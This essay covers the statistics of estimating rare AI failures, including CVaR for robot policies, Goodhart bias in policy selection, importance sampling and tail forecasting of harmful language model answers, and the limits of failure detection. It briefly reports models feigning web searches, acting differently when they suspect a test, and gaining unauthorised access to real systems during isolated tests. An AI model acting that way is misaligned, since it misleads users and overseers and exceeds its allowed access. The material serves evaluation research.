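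The standard deviation across navigation runs was also large, often about 50. If each run's estimate has a standard error of 19 from its test episodes, almost all of the spread comes from training. The average of three runs then has a standard error of 29. Testing each policy for 10,000 episodes instead of 100 would reduce this only to 27, whereas training twelve policies instead of three would reduce it to 14.

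Whether to spend effort on more training runs or more evaluation episodes depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm reliably produces safe policies needs many training runs, because even if three out of three are tail-safe, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of unsafe runs is 63 per cent. The researcher should also report every run's CVaR. A company that will install one particular policy in its robots needs many episodes with that policy, and results from other seeds hardly matter.

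Tetteh and Fleming also reset the simulator with the same 100 seeds for every policy, so each policy is tested on the same layouts. This makes comparisons fairer, but every result depends on those 100 layouts, and anyone who adjusts an algorithm until it scores well on them will partly be fitting to them.

### The best of many scores

Suppose an engineer saves 20 policies, all with a true CVaR_0.1 of 60, and estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 19. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 25. In roughly half of such searches, the policy with the lowest estimate will appear to meet a budget of 25, even though its true CVaR is 60. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The same bias arises when an engineer chooses a stopping point for training, a seed or a setting of λ because it gave the lowest measured CVaR.

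The remedy is to choose the policy on one set of episodes and measure it on a fresh set. On a fresh test with the same error, the chosen policy in this example would pass only about 3 per cent of the time. This protection is lost if the engineer responds to a failed final test by picking another policy and testing again. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one of these unsafe policies has passed is back to about half. The engineer should therefore run the final test only once, or at least report how many policies were put through it.

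### When the test becomes a target

One objection, based on Goodhart's law, is that any published safety measure will become less informative once developers train to meet it. Up to a point, people want developers to do this. If CVaR_0.1 measured the harm perfectly, a developer would be right to focus only on reducing it.

Held-out layouts solve part of the problem, because a developer cannot tune a policy to layouts that nobody has released. But they cannot reveal a fault in the cost function. For example, a robot that learns to cross hazards at twice the speed will halve its cost on new layouts as well as old ones.

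An examiner can also change the test, for instance by adding new kinds of hazard, measuring contact force or reporting CVaR at an unannounced α. This makes narrow tuning less useful. But it also makes results from different years harder to compare, and developers still learn something about the test from each pass or fail. Combining a fixed public test with a smaller, changing private one would keep most of the benefit of both.

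Neither test can show that the measure still tracks the intended goal. To show this, someone has to count injuries and damage after deployment and check whether they fall as the score improves. This evidence arrives late and may be very sparse for rare disasters.

### Rare failures in language models

For a language model, an episode is one response, or one task if the model works as an agent. Researchers mostly record whether an episode failed, not how severe the failure was. If a failed episode has cost 1, any other episode has cost 0, and the probability of failure p is below α, then CVaR_α is p/α, so the hard part is estimating p.

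A model may fail on only a small fraction of attempts at the same dangerous request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave a single answer, built from the most likely token at each step. Over 10,000 attempts, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of the requests. It also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the sample reached about 1,000 answers per request, after which Qwen looked safer.

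To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. They create this version by adding to the model's internal activations a fixed vector based on the average difference between unsafe and safe examples. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If 20 per cent of the sampled answers are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated probability of harm is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answer 95 per cent of the time.

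This technique, importance sampling, could also work for a robot. The simulator would generate dangerous layouts more often than they really occur, and the engineer would give those episodes less weight. In both cases, the estimate will usually be too low if the altered sampling rarely produces the failures that matter. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking wording changes could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar ones.

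### Forecasting beyond the test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the variation between queries. They first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test to riskier ones that the test was too small to include. Using extreme value theory, they assume that −log p follows a power law in n, where p is the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n. They fit this power law to the ten riskiest queries.

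Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. Between those points, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.006, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.02.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. Their forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, their method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

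Small risks can also add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, and both drew queries from the same distribution. Real users change what they ask, sometimes in response to the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts make twelve models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and finds that this probability varies substantially with the prompt distribution. A failure probability is therefore incomplete without a description of the prompts used to estimate it.

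Searching for the worst prompt can uncover a failure, but as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure does not establish its probability. Developers also want typical examples of rare failures so that they can fix them, but these are still difficult to generate. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for doing so, using text patterns that are easy to check, and found none that was both efficient and faithful to how the model fails.

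### Checking forecasts against use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether measurements made before a model's release predict its failure rates afterwards. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model answer instead. They used an automated grader with fixed instructions to count 20 kinds of failure in the new replies, and later applied the same grader to real conversations with the released model.

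In categories where a comparison was possible, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time for failures whose rates changed by at least half, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from prompts that had caused earlier failures. Overall, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming no change. The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

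Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and fewer came from changes in what users asked. If the simulated environment had matched the real one exactly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers who test robots in simulators will probably have the same problem.

Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90 per cent, the same as for a 1-in-1,000 disaster in 100 robot episodes, because both tests run a tenth of the trials needed, on average, to see one failure. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards, which is again importance sampling.

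Their simulation also looks more like ordinary use than conventional tests do. A separate model, asked to tell tests from real conversations, labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of both simulated and real conversations. Behaviour in a test is a weaker guide to behaviour in use when the model suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found internal signs that such awareness had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts from its model Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models.

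Counting failures also depends on detecting them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that were meant to be isolated from the internet. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the fourth case was discovered only when staff were preparing material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

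The 3/n rule assumes that examiners detect every failure. If they detect only half, the upper limit on the failure rate after n apparently clean runs is 6/n, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 6,000 such runs.
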